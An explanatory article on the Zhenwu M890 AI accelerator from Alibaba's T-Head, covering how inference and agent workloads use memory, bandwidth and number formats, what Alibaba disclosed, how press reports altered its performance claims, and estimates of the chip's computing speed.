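# The Zhenwu M890 AI chip: its specifications and its suitability for AI agents

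## How AI chips are described, and what agents ask of them

The Zhenwu M890 is an accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The Chinese chip designer T-Head, which Alibaba owns, announced it on 20 May 2026. Alibaba (2026) offers the chip for both training, which sets a model's weights (the numbers it learns), and inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Alibaba also recommends it for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their results.

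Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, founded T-Head in 2018. It formed the company by merging the chip unit of its research institute, DAMO Academy, with C-Sky Microsystems, a chip design house it bought the same year, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). T-Head's first chip, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, ran trained AI models, and its Yitian 710 of 2021 was a general-purpose server processor. Cheng writes in *Alibaba clears public listing plan for chip unit T-Head* that work on a general-purpose accelerator card began around 2020. T-Head has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong but will remain an Alibaba subsidiary.

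The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since January 2026, it has decided case by case whether to allow sales of the H200, an older accelerator from the American market leader, Nvidia. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to steer Chinese technology companies towards domestic processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

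### Five quantities

Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion. Manufacturers quote the peak speed the arithmetic units would reach if they never had to wait for data. A dense figure assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. A sparse figure assumes that half the weights are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the hardware skip them, and is usually double the dense figure. FLOPS figures are hard to compare unless the manufacturer gives the number format and says whether they are dense or sparse.

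Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), is the amount of data that the accelerator's own memory can hold. The model's parameters, or weights, take up a fixed part of it. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family at 140 GB when each weight takes 16 bits.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads that memory. Current data-centre accelerators reach terabytes per second (TB/s). Most of these accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in one package. Bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while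 their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Inter-chip bandwidth is the rate at which one accelerator exchanges data with others. Large models need it because their weights do not fit on a single chip, so software splits them across several accelerators, which repeatedly exchange partial results as the model runs. Ma and Patterson argue that the delay of each message matters more than bandwidth in these exchanges, at least while the model is generating text, because the messages are small and frequent. A bandwidth figure does not indicate that delay.

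Alibaba quotes 800 GB/s of inter-chip bandwidth for the M890. This figure is easy to mistake for memory bandwidth, which has the same unit and which T-Head did not state in May 2026. Using it to calculate how fast the M890 writes text would be a large mistake, because it would assume that the whole chip has less memory bandwidth than a single stack of HBM3, the 2022 generation of high-bandwidth memory. One stack delivers up to 819 GB/s, according to Ma and Patterson's table, and Nvidia's H100 carries five.

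The last of the five is the precision format, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The M890 supports formats from FP32, which uses 32 bits, to FP4, which uses 4. Using fewer bits reduces memory and bandwidth use in proportion, so the 70-billion-parameter model that takes 140 GB at 16 bits takes about 35 GB at 4. It also reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on what is compressed. Patel and Singh describe methods that store weights in three or four bits with little loss. Activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, are harder to compress. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few activations are often a hundred times larger than the rest, and a simple 8-bit format handles that range badly. Native support for a 4-bit format therefore makes the memory and bandwidth savings possible but doesn't guarantee that a given model will still work well.

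### From prompt to answer

Before any request arrives, the serving software copies the model's weights from storage into the accelerator's memory, where they stay. When a request arrives, it splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Inference then has two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the accelerator processes all the input tokens together, layer by layer. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, the model compares each token with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. A token's key and value do not change as the text grows, so the accelerator stores them in the KV cache. Prefill fills this cache for the whole input and ends by producing the first token of the answer.

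The second phase, decode, generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. At each step, the accelerator passes the latest token through the model's weights, reads the KV cache to relate that token to all the earlier text, chooses the next token and adds an entry to the cache. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the keys and values for the entire text at every step.

The phases strain different parts of the chip. As *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, puts it in terms of the arithmetic, prefill multiplies matrices by matrices and decode multiplies matrices by vectors. In prefill the chip reads a weight from memory once and applies it to every input token. In decode it reads the same weight and applies it to one token, then has to read it again for the next. Engineers express the consequence with the roofline model:

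attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is peak computing speed, *B* is memory bandwidth and *I* is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the work requires per byte the chip reads. Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed when *I* is below *P*/*B*, and peak computing speed limits it when *I* is above that ratio.

An imaginary accelerator with a peak of 1,000 teraFLOPS and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs to perform 250 operations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. It has room for the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Each weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so decode for a single user performs one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units run at 0.4% of their peak. Reading the model's 140 GB of weights for each token takes 35 milliseconds, which limits output to about 29 tokens a second, and doubling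 the FLOPS would not change that. Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt performs about 1,000 operations per byte, well above the 250 needed, so the chip could finish it in about 0.14 seconds, and more FLOPS would shorten that time.

Operators ease the limit on decode by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can then produce a token for every user. This helps less with the KV cache, because each user has a separate one. Patel and Singh conclude that the attention part of decode remains limited by memory bandwidth however many users share the chip. A simulation in *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, suggests that arithmetic matters little for decode, which took only 22% longer when half the processor cores were removed from a modelled H100.

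The cache also takes up memory in proportion to the context, which is all the text the model is processing. Patel and Singh calculate that at 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 42.9 GB for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 17.2 GB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose weights take up 16 GB. The model's design also greatly affects the cache's size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need 618 GB at that length (far beyond what it was built to process) because it keeps separate keys and values for each attention head, while the larger Llama shares them among groups of heads.

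### An agent at work

A chatbot typically answers a question in one pass through these phases, while an agent goes through them many times for one request. Each pass adds to the text the next one must process.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, rules on file access, the name of the working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with reasoning and a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can request another file, make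 an edit or run a check. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the next round starts with all of this still in the context.

With each step, an agent's context grows by what the model wrote and what the tool returned. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded this growth in the daily work of 43 developers. Steps that lengthened the context added an average of 1,719 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. At 1,800 tokens a step, fifty steps add 90,000 tokens. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this would enlarge the KV cache by about 0.6 GB a step, or about 30 GB over fifty steps, for one user with one task.

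If the accelerator reread the whole context at every step, it would have to prefill about 2.3 million tokens over those fifty steps to take in 90,000 new ones, even without counting the initial prompt. Codex avoids this by adding only to the end of the prompt where it can. As Bolin explains, the old prompt is then an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done. This way, prefill work grows in proportion to the session's length rather than its square. The median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded had about 119,000 tokens already in the cache, 875 new tokens to read and 214 to write.

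A session's history can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a session passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a much shorter version and continues from there, a step called compaction. Compaction frees memory, but a session can run for a long time before it happens.

All this reuse depends on the cache still being in memory when the tool returns. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026), which uses sessions collected from researchers working with Claude Code, describes a directory listing that took 49 milliseconds and a test run that took more than half a minute. The median session in that data lasted 36 minutes. Throughout a session, its cache competes with those of other sessions for the memory left free by the weights. These caches can be very large. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026),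 a study of three coding-agent workloads, reports 3 to 134 GB of reusable context for GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

When the space runs out, the serving software evicts one session's cache to make room for another's. The evicted session must then fetch its cache from slower memory, if a copy exists there, or recompute it. On the imaginary accelerator above, running the 70-billion-parameter model, processing the 875 new tokens of a median step takes about an eighth of a second at peak arithmetic speed. If the cache is gone, the step begins with a prefill of about 120,000 tokens, which takes at least 17 seconds.

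## What Alibaba and T-Head disclosed in May 2026

Liu Weiguang, who heads Alibaba Cloud's public cloud business, announced the M890 at the company's summit in Hangzhou on 20 May 2026, according to etnet's *阿里雲發布平頭哥真武M890及ICN Switch互聯芯片* (2026). Alibaba's English press release, whose dateline misprints the year as 2025, covers the chip in five sentences. Alibaba's news page has a shorter English account, which Alibaba Cloud reprinted with a credit to Crystal Liu of Alizila, the group's news site. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *布局AI代理需求 阿里巴巴推新一代真武晶片超節點伺服器* (2026), relays a Chinese-language statement that Alibaba Cloud posted on WeChat. All these texts give the same figures for the chip.

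### The specifications

Alibaba says the M890 has three times the performance of T-Head's previous accelerator, the Zhenwu 810E, but does not specify the task, number format or unit used for the comparison. The M890 has 144 GB of memory, up from 96 GB, and 800 GB/s of inter-chip bandwidth, up from 700 GB/s. Manufacturers often add traffic in both directions when they quote bandwidth, and Alibaba did not say whether it had done so. If it had, an M890 can send at most 400 GB/s to other chips while receiving the same amount.

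The chip supports number formats from FP32 to FP4 "natively", meaning that its arithmetic units work on each format directly. A chip without native FP4 can still store weights in four bits to save memory and bandwidth, but it has to expand them to a wider format before multiplying, so its arithmetic is no faster. A chip can sometimes use another format in place of one it lacks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei's Ascend 910 computes with 8-bit integers instead of 8-bit floating-point numbers and reaches a similar efficiency.

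Alibaba named only the number formats at the two ends of the M890's range. ServerNews' Russian launch report, *Alibaba представила ИИ-ускоритель Zhenwu M890, который втрое быстрее предшественника*, lists three floating-point formats of 16 or 32 bits for training, and floating-point and integer formats of 8 and 4 bits for inference. The specifications that Alibaba Cloud issued in August, when it began renting out M890s, include no integer formats. They identify the 4-bit format as MXFP4, as 钟 (2026) reported in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*. In MXFP4, a block of numbers shares one scaling factor, which lets four bits per number cover a wider range of values. Buyers need to know which 4-bit format the chip uses because they have to convert a model's 4-bit weights if its developers released them in a different one.

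The press release also mentions a "proprietary parallel computing architecture". Every AI accelerator computes in parallel, so the phrase shows little more than that T-Head developed the design itself. Alibaba did not disclose the number of cores, clock speed or cache size. The chips exchange data through T-Head's own protocol, ICN (Inter-Chip Network). ServerNews reports eight ICN ports on each M890, which would mean 100 GB/s per port, but Alibaba's launch texts do not mention ports. A separate switch chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, connects up to 64 accelerators at full bandwidth. Alibaba uses the M890 and the switch in its Panjiu AL128 server.

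The last item is T-Head SAIL, the software stack. An accelerator's software stack usually consists of the compilers, libraries and kernels that turn a developer's model into instructions for the hardware. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as attention. Alibaba wrote in May that SAIL would "unleash the full computational potential" of the chips, but did not name any framework that runs on it. Most developers would ask about frameworks first, since they write for one, such as PyTorch, and seldom for a particular chip. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that T-Head released the stack as open source in July. In August, Alibaba Cloud stated that PyTorch, the training framework Megatron-LM and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang run on the M890 without changes to customers' code.

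### The case for agents

In one sentence of the press release, Alibaba calls the M890 "exceptionally well-suited for complex agentic AI workloads" and says such workloads need a large working memory to hold their context, fast communication so that several agents can coordinate, and low-precision arithmetic to keep execution fast and reduce cost. The chip's 144 GB of memory, 800 GB/s links and FP4 support correspond to these needs. Alibaba does not compare the chip with any competitor's on these three points, so the release does not support the word "exceptionally".

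The argument about memory capacity fits the way agents' caches grow and compete for space. But Alibaba left out memory bandwidth, which determines how fast the chip can read a cache back at each step.

The argument about communication is weaker as Alibaba words it. Agents usually coordinate by sending each other text, and a 1,800-token message is about 7 kilobytes, which an ordinary office network can carry in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Fast links between chips help agents mainly by speeding up the large model behind them. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026) has a more defensible version of the claim, that the chip suits "high-concurrency agentic tasks", meaning many agents working at once. This requires serving many requests at the same time, whether or not the agents communicate with each other.

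Low precision saves memory because each number takes fewer bits. The "rapid execution" depends on how many FP4 operations the chip performs per second and on whether the model still works well at four bits.

The news page keeps only the last part of this case, where Alibaba writes that the range of formats lets one device handle both accurate training and the fast, cheap inference that agents need. Alibaba uses the phrase "designed from the ground up for autonomous AI agents" only for its rebuilt cloud platform. Reuters' *China's Alibaba unveils new AI chip, LLM in push for domestic alternatives* (2026) nevertheless describes the chip itself as "purpose-built" for agents, and ServerNews, citing Reuters, repeats the idea. A chip can suit agents well even if T-Head didn't design it for them, and Alibaba also offers this one for training large models.

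### "GPU memory" and "on-chip memory"

The company's texts differ on where the 144 GB of memory is. The press release describes it as "GPU memory", and the news page as "on-chip memory". The Chinese statement uses 顯存, the ordinary word for a graphics card's memory, which matches the press release. Alibaba Cloud's website also uses "on-chip", but only because it reprints the news page's article.

Engineers normally use "on-chip memory" to mean SRAM, which sits on the same piece of silicon, or die, as the processor's arithmetic units. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of space, because it typically needs six transistors for each bit, while the DRAM in high-bandwidth memory needs one transistor and a capacitor. For comparison, NVIDIA's Groq 3, an accelerator that relies on SRAM, holds half a gigabyte per chip, or 128 GB in a system of 256 chips. An M890 with 144 GB on its die would need as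 much SRAM as 288 Groq 3 chips.

The memory must therefore be in separate chips, most likely in the same package as the processor. Huawei's Ascend 910 has this arrangement, with eight memory stacks beside two processor dies. "On-chip" is then accurate only if "chip" means the whole package. Readers who took it literally would greatly overestimate the M890's speed, because memory built into the processor die can be much faster. The SRAM in the Groq system delivers 40 petabytes per second, or about 156 TB/s per chip, roughly 40 times the 4 TB/s of the imaginary accelerator in the previous section.

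### What the press added

Alibaba did not name the M890's memory type in May, and ServerNews described it as unnamed. In January, T-Head had named the 810E's memory as HBM2e, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Chen (2026) reported in *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*. TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reported on the day of the launch that the M890 uses high-bandwidth memory. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* (2026) and an August report on the chip's customers, 聯合新聞網's *阿里平頭哥真武M890晶片商業化 已有650家外部客戶使用* (2026), also list HBM, but both cite the Chinese hardware site Mydrivers, so they count as one piece of evidence. None of the three reports specifies the HBM generation.

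In *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*, an article on the hardware site Wccftech, Mujtaba reports that the chip uses HBM3 memory but gives no source. Mujtaba also lists a speed of 0.6 petaFLOPS at FP16 and mentions a "Transformer core engine", presumably circuitry for the transformer, the design behind most language models. The company's launch texts contain none of these details. Peddie (2026), in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, and Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* give the same memory type and speed. Digital Citizen based its account on an earlier report, so its agreement adds little evidence.

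Mujtaba's article puts the delay between two linked chips below 150 nanoseconds, a figure that also appears in Alibaba Cloud's August specifications, so Mujtaba may have seen launch material beyond the press release. That makes HBM3 more credible than a guess, but T-Head had not confirmed it. The M890 very likely uses some generation of high-bandwidth memory, since the 810E and most data-centre accelerators do.

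Some reports changed Alibaba's claim by adding to it. Mujtaba wrote in a headline that the company claimed three times the performance of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, but the press release compares the M890 only with the 810E. The H20 comparison probably came from a Mydrivers report, cited by TrendForce, that the 810E performs about as well as the H20. Digital Citizen then presented the threefold advantage over the H20 as Alibaba's own claim. Chen made a smaller change by adding "computing" to "performance" in the headline *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. Alibaba's wording could equally refer to the speed of a complete task, which depends on memory and links as well as arithmetic.

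Alibaba did not disclose the manufacturing process either. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens*, Chinese foundries can make the chip without US-controlled lithography equipment. The article attributes this to "the available reporting" but names no report. ServerNews makes the same claim in almost the same words. The Reuters article on the launch does not mention manufacturing.

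### What a buyer could not work out

Alibaba's launch texts do not state the M890's FLOPS at any precision or its memory bandwidth. Without these figures, a buyer cannot use the roofline model to predict the speed of either phase of inference. If the imaginary accelerator of the previous section had half its arithmetic speed, 500 teraFLOPS, it would need at least 34 seconds to rebuild the lost cache of 120,000 tokens. With half its memory bandwidth, 2 TB/s, it could generate at most 14 tokens a second for a single user. Nothing Alibaba published in May shows whether the M890 is closer to the full or the halved figures. The memory type would have narrowed the range of possible bandwidths, because each generation has a top speed per stack, but a buyer would also need the number of stacks.

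The manufacturing process affects how much computing the chip can do per watt and which foundries can make it. Without knowing the process, a customer planning a large order cannot judge whether T-Head can supply enough chips. ServerNews quotes the research firm Counterpoint on this uncertainty. Power consumption determines the electricity bill and how many chips a data centre can cool. Every 100 watts of continuous draw uses 876 kilowatt-hours a year.

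Alibaba also did not give a price, so its statement that low precision reduces cost has no baseline, and a buyer cannot calculate the cost of a million tokens. CnTechPost reports that some models on Alibaba Cloud's platform cost as little as 1 yuan (about 15 US cents) per million input tokens, but that is the charge for using a model on any hardware, and it may include a profit or a subsidy.

Alibaba published no benchmark results comparing the M890 with a competitor. Benchmarks would show how much of its peak speed the chip reaches on real models, which depends heavily on the software. The news page reports a 35-hour test in which Alibaba's language model Qwen3.7-Max wrote a kernel for the M890, but the test compared that kernel with T-Head's own version on the same chip.

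In August, Alibaba Cloud published specifications for the chip under the name M890P. They added the 4-bit format and the delay between chips, but not FLOPS, memory bandwidth or power. In September, T-Head also disclosed only some specifications for the M890's successor, the V900. Its specification sheet lists memory capacity, inter-chip bandwidth and number formats, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, noted that even a theoretical FLOPS figure was still missing.

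## How fast the chip is, estimated from the threefold claim

The only official statement about the M890's speed is that it has three times the performance of the Zhenwu 810E. Converting that into FLOPS requires knowing the 810E's speed and which measure of performance Alibaba compared, and Alibaba disclosed neither. T-Head published the 810E's specifications on its website on 29 January 2026, but Chen's report on them includes no FLOPS figure.

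### The 810E

The 810E is older than its launch date suggests. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026) identifies it as the PPU, or parallel processing unit, shown in a September 2025 broadcast by the state television network CCTV. A roadmap table in Mujtaba's article dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024 and the M890 to the second quarter of 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note* for T-Head's software also points to an early date, because it lists tuning for clusters of 810Es one version before improved support for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The threefold gain therefore probably took about two years, rather than the four months between the two announcements.

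The CCTV broadcast showed a table comparing T-Head's chip with two that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. The A800 is a version of the A100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2020, with slower links. The H20 is a later chip with much slower arithmetic. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba's brand new AI chip exposed* (2025) reported the memory figures, and EEFocus's *国产 AI 芯片“破局”* (2025) added the link speeds. Neither gives FLOPS, so the last row here uses Nvidia's ratings.

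| | T-Head PPU (810E) | Nvidia A800 | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB HBM2e | 80 GB HBM2e | 96 GB HBM3 |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Peak speed at FP16, dense | not published | 312 teraFLOPS | 148 teraFLOPS |

When the 810E was unveiled in January, Chen wrote that it performed better than the A800 and about as well as the H20. Huanqiu's *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相* (2026) attributes this ranking to industry insiders who had compared "key parameters", and TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) also attributes the H20 comparison to insiders.

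The ranking fits memory and links, where the H20 is ahead of the A800 and the 810E comes close to the H20. Caixin Global likewise places the 810E between the two Nvidia chips in its "hardware parameters". The ranking can't refer to peak 16-bit arithmetic, because the A800 is more than twice as fast as the H20 by that measure, and a chip that beat the A800 would be too. The insiders may well have been right about the 810E's overall usefulness, but their comparison is little help in estimating its FLOPS.

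### What "three times" could mean

The simplest possibility, implied by Chen's headline about triple the "computing performance", is that the M890 performs three times as many operations per second in the same number format. The research group Epoch AI explains that a processor's speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run and how well the chip keeps them supplied with data. Peak FLOPS depend only on the number of units and their speed. For example, T-Head could have tripled the peak by doubling the number of units and making each one 50% faster, and two years is enough time for a redesign on that scale.

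Alibaba could also have compared the two chips in different number formats, because the M890 supports some that the 810E lacks. Alibaba Cloud's *QLean model quantization (v0.1.0)*, the documentation for a model-compression tool, states that the 810E does not support FP8. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* list matrix instructions for 8-bit integers (INT8) and three floating-point formats (FP16, BF16 and TF32), but none for FP8 or FP4. According to Alibaba Cloud's *acext使用指南 (v2.0)*, a guide to T-Head's library for compressed models, the software must expand 4-bit weights before multiplying. It can use the chip's faster integer units only when both weights and activations are 8-bit integers.

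A chip's rated speed depends heavily on the number format. Huawei rates a server with eight of its Ascend 950DT accelerators at 3.40 petaFLOPS at FP16, 6.43 at FP8 and 12.48 at FP4. The same chips are therefore 1.9 times as fast at FP8 as at FP16, and 3.7 times as fast at FP4. A company could advertise more than a threefold gain by quoting FP4 for a new chip and FP16 for an old one, even if the two were equally fast at FP16.

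If the M890's formats scale as Huawei's do, and the 810E is twice as fast at INT8 as at FP16, a threefold claim would imply these gains at FP16:

| Format on the M890 | Format on the 810E | Gain at FP16 behind a threefold claim |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | FP16 | 3.0 times |
| FP8 | FP16 | 1.6 times |
| FP4 | INT8 | 1.6 times |
| FP4 | FP16 | 0.8 times |

In the last case, the M890 would be slower than its predecessor at FP16. That is unlikely for a chip that Alibaba also offers for training, which relies heavily on 16-bit formats. The two middle cases are more plausible because each compares a low-precision format on the M890 with one that customers already use on the 810E.

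Some speed comparisons in this market mix number formats. TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer* recounts that Huawei advertised its Atlas 350 card as delivering 1.56 petaFLOPS at FP4, reportedly 2.87 times the H20. The H20 has no native FP4, and the speed this implies for it, 544 teraFLOPS, matches none of Nvidia's ratings for the chip. This doesn't show that Alibaba also mixed formats, but it is a reason not to assume that an unexplained multiple is a gain in one format.

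Real models gain less from a smaller number format than peak figures suggest. In tests on the 810E from Alibaba Cloud's QLean documentation, output per card was 70 to 77% higher with INT8 than with BF16 for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, depending on the serving program, and 74 to 81% higher for DeepSeek-R1. Part of this gain may come from less communication between cards rather than faster arithmetic, because the INT8 models ran on half as many cards. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that used two cards in both formats gained only 29%, even with more simultaneous requests in the INT8 runs.

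"Performance" could also mean the speed of a complete task. TrendForce, citing Mydrivers, describes the threefold gain as one in "overall performance", which would fit this reading. The result would then depend on the task chosen. The acext guide reports tests of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4-bit weights. Generation was 1.9 times as fast as at FP16 for one user with a 32-token prompt, but ran at two-thirds of the FP16 speed for eight users with 2,048-token prompts. Once the chip is busy, expanding the weights takes more time than their smaller size saves.

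The estimate also depends on which software version the 810E was running. T-Head raised the 810E's average throughput on DeepSeek's models by 28% with a single update, according to the earlier SDK release note. If Alibaba measured the M890 against an 810E without such an update, a threefold lead would shrink to about 2.3 times once the 810E received it.

The Llama tests allow a rough check of the threefold claim for one task, generating text for a single user. The 13-billion-parameter model produced 66 tokens a second at FP16 with the short prompt. Its weights take up about 26 GB, so the card was reading about 1.7 TB/s from memory. If that card was an 810E, an M890 three times as fast in the same format would have to read more than 5 TB/s. Six stacks of HBM3 deliver at most 4.9 TB/s. A threefold gain on this task would therefore need more stacks, a newer generation of memory or a smaller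 number format.

### Three times the H20

The press claim that the M890 is "three times the H20" does not appear in Alibaba's release. It probably came from combining the threefold gain over the 810E with the insiders' view that the 810E matches the H20. That inference holds only if both comparisons concern the same quantity, and the insiders appear to have been comparing memory and inter-chip links. The M890 has only 1.5 times the H20's memory, and its inter-chip bandwidth of 800 GB/s is lower than the H20's 900 GB/s. The claim could be true only of arithmetic speed or speed on some task, and there is little evidence that the 810E equals the H20 in either.

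The H20 is also easy to beat in arithmetic speed, because Nvidia reduced that speed to satisfy export rules. Three times its 148 dense teraFLOPS at FP16 is 444, less than half of what Nvidia's H100 offers. A threefold lead over the H20 would make the M890 a mid-range accelerator in raw speed.

### The 0.6 petaFLOPS figure

Mujtaba describes the M890's reported 0.6 petaFLOPS (600 teraFLOPS) at FP16 as comparable to the A100 and three times as fast as the H20, but these claims are inconsistent. If the 600 is a dense figure, the M890 is 4.1 times as fast as the H20 and 1.9 times as fast as the A100, which Nvidia rates at 312 teraFLOPS. That is a wide gap for chips described as comparable; TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) uses "comparable" for a chip with 345 teraFLOPS, 11% more than the A100.

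A sparse figure fits the A100 much better, because Nvidia's sparse rating for that chip is 624 teraFLOPS, almost the same as the reported 600. But the H20's sparse rating is 296 teraFLOPS, so the M890 would be only twice as fast as the H20.

| How the 600 teraFLOPS are counted | Compared with the A100 | Compared with the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.9 times | 4.1 times |
| Sparse | 0.96 times | 2.0 times |

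The two comparisons conflict whether both figures are dense or both are sparse, because the A100 is 2.1 times as fast as the H20 either way. A chip three times as fast as the H20 would therefore be 1.4 times as fast as the A100, not level with it. Mixing dense and sparse figures doesn't give a ratio of three either, since 600 is 4.1 times the H20's dense rating and 2.0 times its sparse rating.

Alibaba's claim that the M890 is three times as fast as the 810E helps check whether the 600 teraFLOPS figure is dense or sparse. If the figure is dense and the claim refers to FP16, the 810E has 200 dense teraFLOPS, which is 35% more than the H20 but only about two-thirds of the A800's speed. If the figure is sparse, the 810E has just 100 dense teraFLOPS, a third less than the H20. It would then be surprising that insiders ranked it above the A800, even on overall performance. A sparse figure is more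 plausible if Alibaba compared the two chips in different formats, because the M890 could then be only 1.6 times as fast at FP16, which would put the 810E at about 190 dense teraFLOPS.

The 0.6 petaFLOPS figure could still be correct. The contradiction most likely arose because the figure and the comparisons came from different sources. Huanqiu's January article, for example, cites foreign media for a report that an upgraded PPU outperformed the A100, and writers may later have applied that comparison to the M890. T-Head has not confirmed the 0.6 petaFLOPS figure, but it is more believable than the multiples printed with it, because Mujtaba's figure for the delay between chips matches Alibaba Cloud's.

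### A range for the computing speed

Without the 0.6 petaFLOPS report, the threefold claim would only place the M890's FP16 speed between about 240 and 940 dense teraFLOPS. This range assumes that the 810E's FP16 speed lies between the H20's 148 teraFLOPS and the A800's 312, a guess based on which chips the press compares it with, not on any measurement. A threefold gain in the same format would put the M890 between 444 and 936 teraFLOPS. If Alibaba compared different formats and the gain at FP16 was 1.6 times, the range would be about 240 to 500.

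The top of that range is doubtful. It would put the M890 within about 5% of the H100 and H200, which are both rated at 989 dense teraFLOPS at FP16. The Next Web compares the M890 with the H100 generation but reports a remaining gap. ServerNews writes that the chip trails the H100 on several measures, and quotes Counterpoint as finding that it is not a true rival to the H200 in raw silicon performance. Neither article gives a FLOPS figure, so these judgements make the highest estimates less likely without setting a precise upper limit.

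If the reported 0.6 petaFLOPS is correct and refers to FP16, it narrows the range to between 300 and 600 dense teraFLOPS. The lower end assumes that the figure is sparse and the upper end that it is dense. The 444 teraFLOPS implied by "three times the H20" falls inside this range, but this is weak support, given how the claim seems to have arisen. If the report is wrong, only the wider range remains.

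The estimate for the M890 spans a factor of two because it is based on one unsourced report and a multiple of an unpublished number. Examining the chip itself could narrow the range considerably. Huawei, for example, has never published specifications for its Ascend 910B, but analysts who took the chip apart estimated its FP16 speed at about 400 teraFLOPS. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses 376 teraFLOPS, plus or minus 6%.

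The M890 should be faster at lower precision. If its speed scales across formats as the Huawei Ascend 950DT's does, 300 to 600 teraFLOPS at FP16 would become about 570 to 1,130 at FP8 and 1,100 to 2,200 at FP4.

The difference between the low and high estimates, 300 and 600 teraFLOPS, matters most when an agent loses its KV cache. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, rebuilding a cache of 120,000 tokens takes at least 56 seconds at 300 teraFLOPS and 28 seconds at 600. When the cache is still available, prefill for a median coding step takes about 0.4 seconds at 300 teraFLOPS and 0.2 seconds at 600.

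## What the memory, links and number formats allow, by calculation

Alibaba published the M890's memory capacity, inter-chip bandwidth and number formats, which support firmer calculations than the threefold claim does. These specifications determine which models fit on the chip, how much of an agent's history fits alongside them and how fast that history can move to another chip. Alibaba did not publish memory bandwidth, so any calculation of output speed must assume a value for it.

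### The size of a cache

A set of keys and values that a group of attention heads shares is known as a KV head, and the length of each key or value is the head dimension. The KV cache stores one key and one value per token for every KV head in every layer, so its size in bytes is:

cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025, is a useful example because it is too large for most single chips. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 94 layers and 4 KV heads, and vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*, lists a head dimension of 128. Each token therefore adds 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 = 96,256 numbers to the KV cache, or 193 kB at 16 bits. A context of 131,072 tokens (128K) takes up 25.2 GB, or 12.6 GB if the cache stores each number in 8 bits.

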